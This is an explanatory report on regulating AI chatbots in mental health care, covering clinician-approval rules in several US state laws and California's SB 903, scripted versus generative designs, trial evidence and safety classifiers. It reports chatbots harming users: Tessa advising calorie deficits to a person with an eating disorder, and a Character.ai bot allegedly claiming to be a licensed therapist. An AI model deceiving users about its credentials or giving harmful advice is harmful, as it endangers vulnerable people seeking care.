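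The California Psychological Association and the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists argue that AI tools work from statistical patterns and cannot reliably recognise a crisis, or the subtle cues that experienced clinicians have learned to detect. They make this argument in a letter supporting SB 903, a California bill on AI in psychotherapy. The letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis written for legislators. Joy Alafia, who runs the family therapists' association, adds that a chatbot can make a psychotic episode worse, or simply validate what a client says when the client needs guidance. Her comments appear in a press release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*.

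A clinician also owes each patient a duty of care and can lose their licence for neglecting it. A chatbot has no licence for a board to suspend, even if it gives a thousand users the same bad advice. Its developer may face a fine or a lawsuit, but has never assessed the patient and usually hasn't agreed to treat them.

The American Psychological Association made a similar argument in a December 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The association reasoned that licensing exists to protect consumers, so the rules that stop unqualified people from calling themselves psychologists should also cover chatbots. It cited a lawsuit by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024. She alleges that a chatbot on the role-playing service Character.ai falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999.

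Clinician approval is meant to close this gap by making a licensed person responsible for each therapeutic decision. The argument from accountability supports this arrangement better than the argument from training does. A clinician who approves a typed draft still puts their licence at risk, but they can't hear the patient's voice or see how the patient is sitting, so they can't use much of the judgment that Barron describes.

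The associations' members also have jobs to protect. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a statement that the Illinois law will protect both patients and the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers, although the law's purpose clause mentions only people seeking care. In California, one of the four sponsors of SB 903 was a trade union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers. These interests don't refute the argument about accountability, and the technology companies on the other side have a commercial interest too.

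### Whether a human must always be in the loop

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences asked six contributors, "Must there always be a human in the loop?" The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman answers yes most firmly. He thinks AI should add to clinical judgment and never operate independently of it. His main reason is that no one has shown that AI can evaluate its own workings without bias, so human experts outside the system have to assess what happens to patients. He cites research in which AI tools performed adequately on multiple-choice medical questions but not in conversations between doctors and patients.

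Kleinman's reason supports independent evaluation more directly than approval of each message. A clinic could have outside experts examine its patients' outcomes every few months and still let the chatbot reply on its own in between. Kleinman rejects this arrangement, but for the more general reason that relationships, communication and judgment are central to care.

Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers behind the Therabot trial, supports human oversight for now. He says its main drawback is the cost of staff, but he considers the risks of going without it unacceptable at present: harmful replies, missed crises, bias and unhealthy dependence. He thinks no generative system can yet safely treat a diagnosed mental health condition on its own. But he says that oversight can take different forms, and that the amount should depend on the evidence of a product's safety and effectiveness. His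 own trial probably wouldn't have met a strict rule that clinicians approve replies before delivery, because its staff appear to have read them after participants received them.

Barron would vary the level of human oversight by task. He would let software book appointments or give standard information about sleep, but would want significant human oversight of definitive diagnoses. For each task, he suggests comparing the AI with people doing the same job.

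Two contributors disagree that a human is always needed. One of them, law professor Hank Greely, would require a human until solid evidence shows that AI alone works as well or better for some treatments and some patients. He puts the burden of proof on those promoting AI, but if they meet it, he sees no need for a human in its direct use. He also allows that people in the loop could sometimes interfere and make care worse.

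The psychologist Robert Levenson sees human involvement as a useful precaution while research is scarce. He also points out that people tire and lose concentration, and he expects horrifying cases to distract attention from how often chatbots and human therapists fail. He adds that if software proves good at spotting signs of suicide risk in recordings of therapy, patients may want an AI to check their human therapist.

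Alison Darcy says that the World Health Organization, the American Psychological Association, the American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association are all calling for more clinical oversight and a human in the loop.

Jacobson and Greely agree more than their answers suggest, since both want a human involved today and would let evidence change that. Kleinman uses the word "always", which makes the requirement permanent. None of the six explicitly asks that a clinician approve every message, and a clinician who reads transcripts the next day could also meet the organisations' call for a human in the loop. The strict version of the view is easier to find in legislation.

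### What seven state laws require

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on 4 August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and for "supplementary support", such as keeping therapy notes or finding referrals. The professional remains fully responsible for everything the system produces. If AI assists with a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count.

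The Act then lists four things that a professional may not let AI do:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states

A licensed clinician's approval makes a difference only to the third. The Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes emotional support and reassurance, so a chatbot in a clinic is not allowed to comfort a client, even if a therapist is watching the conversation live.

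It is less clear whether a therapist may use AI to draft messages and then edit and send them. The therapist would be the one interacting with the client, which suggests that this is lawful. But the Act lets professionals use AI only for administrative and supplementary support, and its definitions of both exclude therapeutic communication. On that reading, Illinois forbids AI-drafted therapeutic messages even if a therapist reviews them before sending.

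The definition of a licensed professional also leaves out physicians. Read literally, it would stop a psychiatrist from giving the approval that the Act requires, which seems odd for a law about qualified care. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, depending partly on the harm done. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed a limited exemption for research, on the grounds that studies with proper safeguards would not weaken consumer protection.

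Six other states have passed laws on AI in psychotherapy, and a comparison in the National Law Review shows how much they differ. The table combines that comparison with the text of the Illinois Act. "No rule described" means the comparison mentions none for that state.

| State | Who may offer AI therapy | What a clinician may delegate to AI | Whether review and approval makes it lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
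| Illinois | Only a licensed professional may conduct therapy | Administrative and supplementary support | Yes for recommendations and treatment plans; no for therapeutic communication or detecting emotions |
| Nevada | AI providers may not make mental health chatbots available or claim that AI can provide psychotherapy | Generally, administrative tasks only | Generally no |
| Maine | Therapy must come from a qualified professional | Certain functions, including recommendations and treatment plans, but not independent clinical decisions | Yes for those functions |
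| Colorado | Companies may offer chatbots but may not represent AI as a therapist | Certain functions, including recommendations and treatment plans, but not independent clinical decisions | Yes for those functions |
| Rhode Island | Therapy must come from a qualified professional | With limited exceptions, not the determining of recommendations or treatment plans | Generally no for recommendations and treatment plans |
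| Vermont | Therapy must come from a qualified professional | No rule described | No rule described |
| Tennessee | Companies may offer chatbots but may not represent AI as a therapist | No rule described | No rule described |

Of the seven laws, only Nevada's closely fits the headline *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, under which Ruder (2026) groups them all in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review. Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont reserve therapy for qualified people, so a chatbot's legal status there depends on whether what it does counts as therapy. Tennessee and Colorado restrict what companies may claim about their chatbots. From January 2027, Colorado will also stop health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy, which could hurt a company's sales, but people could still pay for the chatbot themselves.

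Tennessee and Colorado would probably allow a company to sell a generative app for low mood that involves no clinicians and isn't presented as a therapist. Nevada would likely treat the same app as a prohibited mental health chatbot. In Illinois, the company would have to argue that the app is self-help material, which the Act exempts if it doesn't purport to offer therapy.

Calling these laws "bans" also obscures their rules for clinicians. In Colorado, Maine and Illinois, a psychologist may have AI propose a treatment plan, then correct and approve it. Nevada generally prohibits this, and Rhode Island allows it only if a limited exception applies, even though no chatbot talks to the patient. A company or clinic that relied on the headline would overestimate the restrictions in Tennessee and might miss that Nevada restricts therapists as well as software.

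### California's SB 903

California came close to adding an eighth law. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 903 on 21 January 2026. The bill had the same short title as the Illinois Act, and its early versions also flatly prohibited certain uses of AI. In July, an Assembly committee proposed amendments that made "review and approval by a licensed professional" an exception to all the prohibitions. The amended bill therefore gave clinicians more freedom than Illinois does.

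CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text. In psychotherapy and in screening people for it, AI would need a licensed professional's approval to make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with patients, produce diagnoses or treatment plans, detect emotions, or judge how urgently someone needed care. An AI tool could talk to patients without approval if the FDA had cleared it for that use and it complied with federal health privacy law. Companies could not advertise a companion chatbot, meaning one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, as a therapist or as providing therapy.

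The bill also divided responsibility between clinicians and their employers. A clinician who used AI had to use it appropriately, and an employer who required or authorised the tool had to ensure its deployment complied with the law. Under the bill, clinicians would not face discipline for a violation that resulted solely from a feature they couldn't control in a tool their employer required. This addresses the worry that, under approval rules, employers will choose the software and leave clinicians to take the blame for it.

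The two associations quoted above sponsored the bill, along with the California Behavioral Health Association and the healthcare workers' union. School psychologists, school counsellors, county behavioural health directors, the state parent–teacher association and the state labour federation also supported it. But the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses family therapists and clinical social workers, gives its position on the July version as "support if amended" in its *Bill Analysis* (2026).

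The opponents, who registered as "oppose unless amended", included the technology group TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the telehealth company Teladoc, the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association. In a joint letter, the hospital and medical associations argued that existing licensing law already prohibited AI from delivering psychotherapy, and that the new section would restrict screening and scheduling tools that help patients reach the right care. The Assembly nevertheless passed the bill by 74 votes to 1 on 30 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 40 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

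Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. Law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), reports that he considered its definitions and scope so broad that they would harm legitimate clinical tools never meant to replace psychotherapy. The National Law Review quotes his objection to "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". He supported the bill's aim and invited a narrower version.

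His objection fits the bill's final text, which let software give patients a standard questionnaire, add up the score and send it to a clinician without prior approval. But if the software used the score to sort patients into urgent and routine cases, a clinician had to approve each result, so a clinic that screened hundreds of people a week this way would have needed hundreds of approvals.

On the same deadline, Newsom signed AB 1979, which covers health care generally. From 1 January 2027, health facilities, clinics and physicians must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgment whenever AI output informs a patient's care. They may not use AI to independently perform a licensed professional's clinical functions. A breach counts as unprofessional conduct, which medical and other licensing boards can punish.

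AB 1979 keeps the principle behind SB 903 but drops the requirement that a clinician approve each listed use. A hospital could comply by training its clinicians to question the software's suggestions and giving them time to do so, without requiring them to sign every screening result. The law does little about apps sold directly to the public. A business that offers a health care chatbot to consumers must follow the confidentiality rules for health care providers, but not the other rules that apply to providers.

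Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected workers from retaliation for following or rejecting an AI system's output when exercising their professional judgment. He considered the bill's standard of evidence impractical and thought the labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge such complaints. The veto matters for any approval rule because a clinician's approval protects patients only if the clinician can withhold it without risking their job.

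Padilla has said he will bring SB 903 back. As of 4 December 2026, the veto was the last action on the bill, and no successor could yet have been introduced in the new legislative session, which convenes on 7 December. CBS News' *Newsom wraps up final legislative session ahead of California governor's office exit* (2026) reports that Newsom leaves office in January, so a new bill would go to a different governor.

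### The objection that approval creates a bottleneck

TechNet's main complaint about SB 903 was that it would delay care. In the Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice, California lawmakers try to set some*, Robert Boykin, the group's California director, argues that every county is short of behavioural health workers and that the bill would create a "clinician bottleneck" for tools that help patients reach care faster. If no clinician is free to approve a screening result, the patient waits, even if the result was correct.

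The bill's supporters cite the same shortage. Padilla's office says that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, and it treats this as the reason people turn to unsafe chatbots. Le Ondra Clark Harvey of the California Behavioral Health Association told legislators that chatbots can give inaccurate information or mishandle a crisis, and that the difference between a clinician and an automated response can be "life altering". Supporters can also point out that the bill allowed AI to do paperwork, which takes up time that clinicians could spend with patients.

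The two sides disagreed most sharply about screening. Benjamin Eichert of the healthcare workers' union says that AI has spread fastest in intake and triage, and without safeguards. His union has complained to state regulators about an online screening tool at the health provider Kaiser Permanente. Patients who think they may have anxiety or depression answer multiple-choice questions, and according to the complaint, the tool immediately recommends care. The union infers from the speed that no licensed professional reads the answers.

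Kaiser replies that the tool does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions or determine medical necessity. Regulators were still investigating when the Los Angeles Times reported the dispute, and it wasn't clear whether SB 903 would have covered the tool. The complaint shows why the union wanted the rule, but the speed of the recommendations is not evidence that they were bad.

The harm from the bottleneck depends on what patients get while they wait. If a clinician can check a result the same afternoon, approval causes little delay and may catch a suicidal patient whom the software marked as routine. If the check takes two weeks, some patients will give up, and others will ask a general-purpose chatbot instead. Neither side has publicly estimated how long approval would take or how many dangerous errors it would prevent.

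The objection is also stronger for some tasks than for others. A therapist might approve a treatment plan once and revise it every few weeks, which is close to what therapists already do. A chatbot can exchange dozens of messages with each patient in a week, and approving all of them would be much more work. Screening falls between the two because it requires only one decision per patient but involves many patients. Newsom's objection to approving routine screening results therefore doesn't count against a rule that covers only diagnoses and treatment plans.

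The FDA exception in SB 903 would also have let a developer that satisfied the agency run its chatbot without a clinician approving the conversations. This is close to Jacobson's and Greely's position, because a product could operate independently if the evidence supported it. Someone who agrees with Kleinman that AI should never operate independently of clinical judgment would have to reject the exception, though the two psychotherapy associations sponsored the bill.

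### Chatbots that the rules do not reach

Most people who use a chatbot for support don't use one that belongs to a clinic. The Los Angeles Times notes that general-purpose chatbots are largely free, available at any hour and not overseen by licensed professionals. OpenAI has reported that about 1.2 million people a week share thoughts of suicide with ChatGPT. A rule that a clinician must approve what a patient receives has little effect on these conversations, because no clinician is involved and the user is often not legally a patient.

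The wording of the laws mostly confirms this. In Illinois, the four prohibitions on what AI may do apply to licensed professionals, and therapeutic communication means communication in a "clinical or professional setting". The separate ban on offering therapy without a licensed professional could apply more broadly, since the Act defines therapy to include services that "improve" a person's mental health. A regulator might argue that this covers a general-purpose assistant used for an evening of counselling. The company could reply that it never offered therapy and that the exemption for self-help materials applies.

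Colorado's and Tennessee's chatbot rules depend on what the company claims. A company that markets an assistant for homework and recipes isn't claiming that it is a therapist, whatever users discuss with it. Nevada's ban covers AI mental health chatbots, so it probably wouldn't apply to a general-purpose product unless the provider presented it as a mental health chatbot. SB 903 would not have changed much for general-purpose products either, because its approval rule applied only to psychotherapy services and screening for them, and its companion chatbot rule concerned advertising.

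Role-playing characters are harder to classify. The Los Angeles Times describes a chatbot character named "Psychologist" that claims expertise in empathy and active listening and offers advice to anxious users. A disclaimer in smaller print says that the character is AI and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. The name amounts to the kind of claim that Colorado and Tennessee prohibit, but the disclaimer contradicts it. A regulator would have to decide whether a distressed user is more likely to believe the name or the disclaimer.

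These limits could encourage companies to avoid clinicians. A clinic that adds a carefully supervised chatbot to its therapy may break the law in Illinois or Nevada, while a company that employs no therapists and calls its product a "wellness companion" has a better chance of escaping the rules. Some states cover such products separately. California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to assess risks and, in certain cases, to notify parents if their child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Utah expressly permits mental health chatbots that disclose that they are AI.

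## The view that chatbots should send only content approved in advance

Most services have too few clinicians to approve every message a chatbot sends, but they may have enough to approve its content once, before anyone uses it. On this view, a mental health chatbot should send only sentences that people have written or checked beforehand. Scripted chatbots meet this requirement, and so do chatbots that retrieve approved content, provided that no language model rewrites the stored answers.

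### The case for approving content once

The main argument for this view is that a clinician has reviewed every message before any user sees it. Someone who opens a scripted app at three in the morning gets a reviewed reply even though no clinician is awake. Advance review also gives the clinician time to check each message against treatment guidelines and ask a colleague, which a reviewer clearing live drafts can rarely do. The amount of review work stays much the same whether the app has a hundred users or a million.

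Tessa is one of the best-documented scripted chatbots. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team adapted it from a web programme called Student Bodies. Human moderators had encouraged users of the web programme, and an earlier comparison found that this improved outcomes. But paying moderators made it impractical to reach large numbers of people, so the team wrote Tessa's encouragement in advance.

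Approved content is also easier to trace. If a reply turns out to be harmful, the developer can find the stored sentence and the rule that selected it, then correct the reply for every user at once. If a language model produces a bad reply, the developer can change the model's instructions or training but can't be sure that it won't produce a similar one later. The developer should also be able to trace an approved reply to the person who approved it, who is responsible for it much as the author of a self-help book is responsible for its advice.

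Fixed content can help people, at least in the short term. In the first randomised trial of Woebot, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, most students used the app nearly every day for two weeks, and their depression fell significantly. The team had also predicted that anxiety would fall more than in a group given only information, but the results did not confirm this. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction with a scripted chatbot in everyday use, though satisfied users may have been more willing to answer the survey.

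### What became of Woebot and Wysa

A typical Woebot session lasted five to ten minutes. According to *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, it usually began with a mood check-in and continued with a guided CBT conversation, sometimes including a short video. The app prompted users to seek help if they disclosed a risk.

The commercial app appears to have stayed scripted until it closed in 2025. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes the closure to uncertain regulation and a growing preference for generative systems. Neither reason suggests that the scripts were unsafe. The company built a generative version, but only for research. The FDA had cleared neither that version nor the scripted one used in the same trial.

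Wysa currently combines generative AI with fixed rules. This could mean that a model interprets the user's message and the software sends an approved sentence, or that the rules choose the topic and the model writes the reply. Only the first arrangement would satisfy someone who wants all content approved in advance, so a clinic considering Wysa would need to ask the company which one it uses.

### How European device rules apply to each design

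Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that European device rules depend on a product's intended use. A scripted chatbot meant to treat depression is therefore a medical device, while a generative one for general wellbeing may not be.

If the chatbot is a device, its manufacturer must place it in a risk class. In Class I, the lowest, the manufacturer can certify the product itself. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts at Class IIa, which requires clinical evidence, a quality management system and review by an outside body. The class rises to IIb if an error could seriously worsen a person's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Adding human oversight doesn't bring this software below Class IIa.

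The way a chatbot produces its text then affects how hard it is to show that the product is safe. Marsfeldt and colleagues compare three designs:

| Design | What the manufacturer must validate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | The stored responses and the rules that select them, all of which clinicians can check in advance | Writing enough scripts for the many ways people phrase things |
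| Retrieval-augmented | The accuracy of the search and matching, as well as the source documents | Showing that the system finds the right passage |
| Purely generative | Consistent safety and performance across the intended clinical use | Nobody can list the possible replies |

The retrieval row covers both systems that send a stored answer unchanged and systems in which a model rewrites it. Prof. Valmed, which retrieves from a controlled database to support decisions about diagnosis and treatment, was the first chatbot certified as a Class IIb medical device. Marsfeldt and colleagues knew of no purely generative model with medical device certification. This record favours controlled content, but supporting a medical decision is a different task from replying to someone in distress.

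A scripted chatbot can also fall outside the European Union's AI Act, but only if it uses nothing beyond if-then rules and decision trees. Woebot's machine-learning classifier for worrying statements would have brought the chatbot under the Act, even though people had written every reply. A developer could therefore reduce its legal duties by leaving out such a safety feature.

The device rules create a similar problem when a chatbot asks about suicide. A standard message with a helpline number generally doesn't make the software a medical device. An automatic alert to a clinician does, probably in Class IIb, and a chatbot that counsels people through a crisis may fall into Class III. But a manufacturer whose chatbot asks about suicidal thoughts and ignores the answers risks breaking the rules or facing a negligence claim. The standard message is therefore the cheapest way to respond, whether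 or not it is best for the user.

These conclusions come from researchers and legal scholars who analysed a chatbot for stroke survivors, and a stroke clinician checked the results. They describe their work as interpretation rather than a guide to compliance. A regulator could judge a mental health chatbot differently because its users face different risks.

### What trials show about scripted and generated replies

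The Woebot trial by Campellone and colleagues is the most direct comparison because both groups used the same exercises. An outside research company randomly assigned 81 adults to the generative version and 79 to the scripted one. The trial excluded people who had attempted suicide in the previous year or who reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent.

The developers added several checks to the language model. A separate model screened out off-topic messages, and the supplier's filter looked for harmful content. The model had standing instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice. The software checked each draft for banned words before sending it. Before the trial, testers also played 42 invented users in conversations with the system.

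Neither group had any serious or product-related adverse events. The two groups were about equally satisfied and felt a similar bond with the chatbot. The clearest difference was that the generative version was better at understanding users' problems.

The safety results are reassuring about a tightly restricted system, but the trial was too small to detect rare harm. When an event never occurs, a common rule of thumb estimates its highest plausible rate as three divided by the number of observations. That is about 1 in 27 for 81 people, and about 1 in 740 for the 2,207 generated replies, none of which broke the preset rules. A service sending a million replies a week could therefore send more than 1,300 that broke a rule. The uncertainty is even greater because replies to the same user are not independent.

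The trial also provides little evidence about dangerous conversations, because Woebot's classifier kept the worrying statements it detected from reaching the language model. The researchers, who were testing their own company's product, did not report whether either version reduced depression or anxiety.

The meta-analysis by Shao and colleagues, published in October 2026, covers more people but can't compare the designs. It pools randomised trials among university students. Chatbots reduced depression by about 0.41 standard deviations in three comparisons with waiting lists, and anxiety by about 0.44 in four comparisons with waiting lists or a self-help e-book. The depression trials tested one scripted chatbot, one generative chatbot and one hybrid, but in three countries and with different treatments, so it would be unclear whether design explained any difference in their results.

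Shao and colleagues warn against concluding that design makes no difference just because the pooled results were consistent with each other. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low and treat claims about design as ideas for future trials to test. Their two comparisons with another chatbot don't settle the question either, because they tested the scripted program MYLO against ELIZA, which also follows rules. The meta-analysis pooled only symptom scores, and a chatbot could lower average depression while giving a few users dangerous replies.

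### How approved content still fails

Whether an approved sentence is kind or cruel can depend on the message it answers. Chan and colleagues saw this when they reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users of Tessa, a scripted chatbot.

In one exercise, Tessa asked users what made them feel good about themselves. One wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, another user wrote, "Don't eat." Tessa's scripted reply told them to pat themselves on the back for their hard work. A clinician reviewing either reply without the user's message would probably have approved it.

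The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and used software that sorts messages by tone. After the change, the reply to "Don't eat" thanked the user for thinking about the question. It no longer praised the plan but didn't challenge it.

Tessa's crisis detection also made mistakes. One user wrote that conversations criticising her body were only hurting her, and the word "hurting" set off questions about suicide. She said she wasn't suicidal, but the chatbot kept her in a loop for another ten lines, and she never came back. The team left the crisis module on in case of a real emergency, accepting that it might raise more false alarms.

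Even when a scripted chatbot detects danger, it may be able to do very little. The scripted chatbot ED ESSI, for example, offers a 30-minute session to people waiting for eating disorder treatment. According to *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, it can't alert services itself, and it either gives the user crisis contacts or ends the session.

Rewording an approved answer also carries a risk even if the model keeps all the facts. Marsfeldt and colleagues compare two answers to a patient who asks whether to take a blood thinner in the morning. One reports that the patient's medical record lists noon, and the other says, "No, you are supposed to take that at noon." Both use the same data, but the second corrects the patient's treatment and could help qualify the chatbot as a medical device. A model that rewrites stored answers to sound more natural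 might easily turn the report into an instruction that the clinician never approved.

Chan and colleagues found most of Tessa's faults by reading transcripts. Seven people spent no more than 60 hours on this over six months. In the last 26,305 comments they found only a few minor errors, though they had no common standard for what counted as a problem. They recommend regular review even after the content is final, because later changes can introduce new faults. Their experience suggests that approval in advance works best with some monitoring after messages are sent.

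### The Tessa case

Tessa became widely known in 2023, after its software changed. The original version led women at risk of an eating disorder through eight conversations about topics such as body image, exercise and healthy eating. According to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*, the programme reduced the women's concerns about their weight and shape and may help to prevent eating disorders.

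The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity that had helped fund the work, began offering Tessa free in February 2022, according to a WIRED report in the AI Incident Database. The technology company Cass, formerly X2AI, operated it. In WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said that a 2022 systems upgrade included an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to write new answers. After the upgrade, users could receive text that no eating disorder specialist had approved.

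In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. During the conversation, it told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and advised her to eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell explained that a focus on weight loss fuels an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after she sent screenshots. Less than a week earlier, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023), NEDA had announced plans to replace its helpline staff with Tessa. NEDA later said that closing the helpline and offering Tessa were separate decisions.

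NEDA and Cass explained the failure differently. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, at first called Tessa a "closed product" and said nothing similar had appeared among its 5,289 users. According to a VentureBeat report in the AI Incident Database, she also said Cass had reported unusual activity that suggested an attack by malicious people or bots. NEDA told Cheddar News that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Thompson later said Cass had never told NEDA about the upgrade and that NEDA would not have approved it. Rauws replied that the change was part of NEDA's contract. An outsider can't tell who was right without seeing the contract.

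People who favour approved content can argue that Tessa failed because Cass abandoned that approach, but an earlier complaint complicates this argument. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who runs an eating disorder association in Massachusetts, reported that Tessa had told her to choose healthy snacks such as fruit over "unhealthy" ones such as chips. Rauws said this text was scripted. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, denied that her team had written it.

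The text disappeared soon after the complaint, but it isn't clear from the public accounts who wrote or approved it. Fixed content lets a developer trace a bad sentence to its author, but only if the developer records who approved each sentence and when. The complaint also shows how advice that suits most people can be wrong for a particular group. Marsfeldt and colleagues similarly note that advice to exercise and eat healthily can be inappropriate for someone with anorexia.

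Sharp, Torous and West (2023) argue in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that nobody can assume a chatbot's trial results still apply after a software upgrade. Tessa is a good example, since the evidence for it came from a version that users were no longer getting. Sharp and colleagues also argue that the original Tessa was not truly rule-based, citing its reply about "great qualities". That reply is weaker evidence, because Chan and colleagues identify it as standard prewritten praise, although they do call Tessa a hybrid because it used AI to judge the tone of messages and detect suicidal ones.

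A rule that chatbots send only approved content therefore has to cover software changes as well as the wording of messages. In Europe, a substantial change to a medical device in Class IIa or above typically requires new clinical evidence and another outside review. A charity that offers a less regulated product could ask for similar protection in its contract, such as a ban on new features until its own specialists have tested them.

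### Rigid replies and the hybrid alternative

The main objection to fixed content is that it is too rigid to help. Kotov and colleagues write that predefined replies tend to be unnatural, impersonal or repetitive, which makes the chatbots less effective. Tessa's transcripts contain examples. One user asked whether to eat when hungry or to have three meals and two snacks a day, and pointed out that these weren't the same. Tessa responded with a chart for rating hunger. Another user, stuck in a loop, told the chatbot to get in touch when it had a brain. People who give up like this may turn to a general-purpose chatbot instead.

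The Woebot trial gives this objection only partial support. The scripted version misunderstood nearly a third of users' problems, but its users were about as satisfied as the other group and had slightly more sessions on average. The trial lasted two weeks, which may have been too short for the repetition to become tiresome. Chan and colleagues conclude that scripted chatbots work best for information and simple conversations, because errors multiply as conversations grow longer and more complex. By that reasoning, a script suits ED ESSI's single session better than months of open-ended conversation.

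A hybrid chatbot could keep approved text for dangerous subjects and let a language model write only where a poor reply would do little damage. The generative Woebot partly worked this way. In one example, it restated the user's problem and asked, "Is that right?" The user could then correct a misunderstanding before the exercise continued. Generating replies like this addresses the scripted version's main weakness at fairly low risk.

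Another approach is to restrict what the model can say. *ProKnow* (Roy, Rawte and colleagues, 2023) describes software that generates follow-up questions about depression and anxiety. Psychiatrists approved a set of questions and ranked them in a clinical order. The software then scored each question proposed by a language model on its probability, its place in the clinical order, its similarity to a medical knowledge base and its match with a list of clinical terms. It output the question with the highest total.

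Roy and colleagues report that this made the questions 89% safer, but they measured safety by how well a question matched the listed terms. A question such as "Why hasn't your antidepressant cured your depression yet?" contains suitable terms and could still hurt the person who reads it. They also used a paraphrasing model to expand the approved examples into 800,000 training items, far more than four psychiatrists could have checked.

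The difficulty for any hybrid is identifying low-risk messages. A question about healthy eating goals seems harmless, but a user might answer, "Don't eat." The software therefore has to assess each answer as well as the topic, and it can misread an answer as Tessa did. A cautious developer could use approved text to answer every doubtful message, though some replies would be stilted. That text would need to be good, because users may receive it just after disclosing something painful.

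A hybrid may also face stricter regulation. Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that regulators classify an integrated chatbot by its riskiest function. A manufacturer can try to certify the medical part separately, but regulators may reject the division if the parts work closely together or the company sells them as one product.

Clinicians who approve a hybrid's scripts would also need to approve the rule for when the language model may reply. They could test that rule on past conversations before release, including ones in which a harmless question received a worrying answer.

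## The view that clinicians should supervise the service rather than each reply

In a third view, a language model can write replies and send them immediately, without anyone approving each one, while software monitors for danger. Clinicians decide who may use the service, read some or all of the conversations afterwards, and take over when a patient needs a person.

### The case for supervising the service

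Clinics already supervise trainees this way. A psychologist responsible for a trainee picks suitable patients, listens to recordings and steps in if a patient gets worse, but she doesn't approve each sentence before the trainee says it. A clinician who reads a week of a patient's conversations can also notice a slow decline that a colleague approving single drafts would miss.

This arrangement keeps the speed and flexibility of generated replies, and lets one clinician look after many more people. Limbic, a company that sells such a service, says 73% of providers across Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, can't accept new patients, mainly because their caseloads are full.

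When clinicians supervise the service, each party is also responsible for what it controls. The developer is responsible for the model, the software that detects danger, and every update to either. The deployer is responsible for having enough staff, at the right hours, to act on alerts. The clinician who prescribes or supervises the chatbot is responsible for judging whether it suits a patient and for how they respond to alerts.

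This division can leave it unclear who is responsible when the software misses a message that hints at suicide. The clinician can say that no alert arrived, the developer that a clinician was supervising, and the clinic that it paid for both safeguards. The quality of the detection software therefore matters more than it would if a clinician had to approve every reply.

### How software can catch a dangerous conversation

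The safety layer that Areias and colleagues tested consists of a classifier, a second model that checks the classifier's flags, and crisis instructions for the chatbot's next reply. The classifier labels each message as safe, a risk of self-harm, or a risk of harm to others. The team tuned it to miss as few risky messages as possible, so it also raises false alarms.

The second model, which the team calls a pass-gate, is GPT-5-chat with a written policy on what counts as a real risk. It confirms the flag if the user seems to be in danger now or soon, for example because they are asking about methods of suicide. On one existing set of single messages, the gate cut false alarms from 10% of the safe messages to under 2%, but it also caused about one more dangerous message in every hundred to be missed.

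If the gate confirms a risk of self-harm, the chatbot's model receives instructions to acknowledge what the user said, express concern openly, and suggest a crisis line if the danger is imminent. The model should keep talking instead of ending the conversation. If the risk is unclear, it should ask before doing anything more drastic. The instructions stay in force over the following messages.

The evaluation used 200 invented patients rather than real ones. Language models created them from 583 accounts of mental health problems in an existing research collection. Another model then played these patients in 662 conversations with two chatbots, with and without the safety layer. Five psychologists marked the risky messages. A conversation counted as risky if at least one of them marked anything in it, and 499 conversations met that standard.

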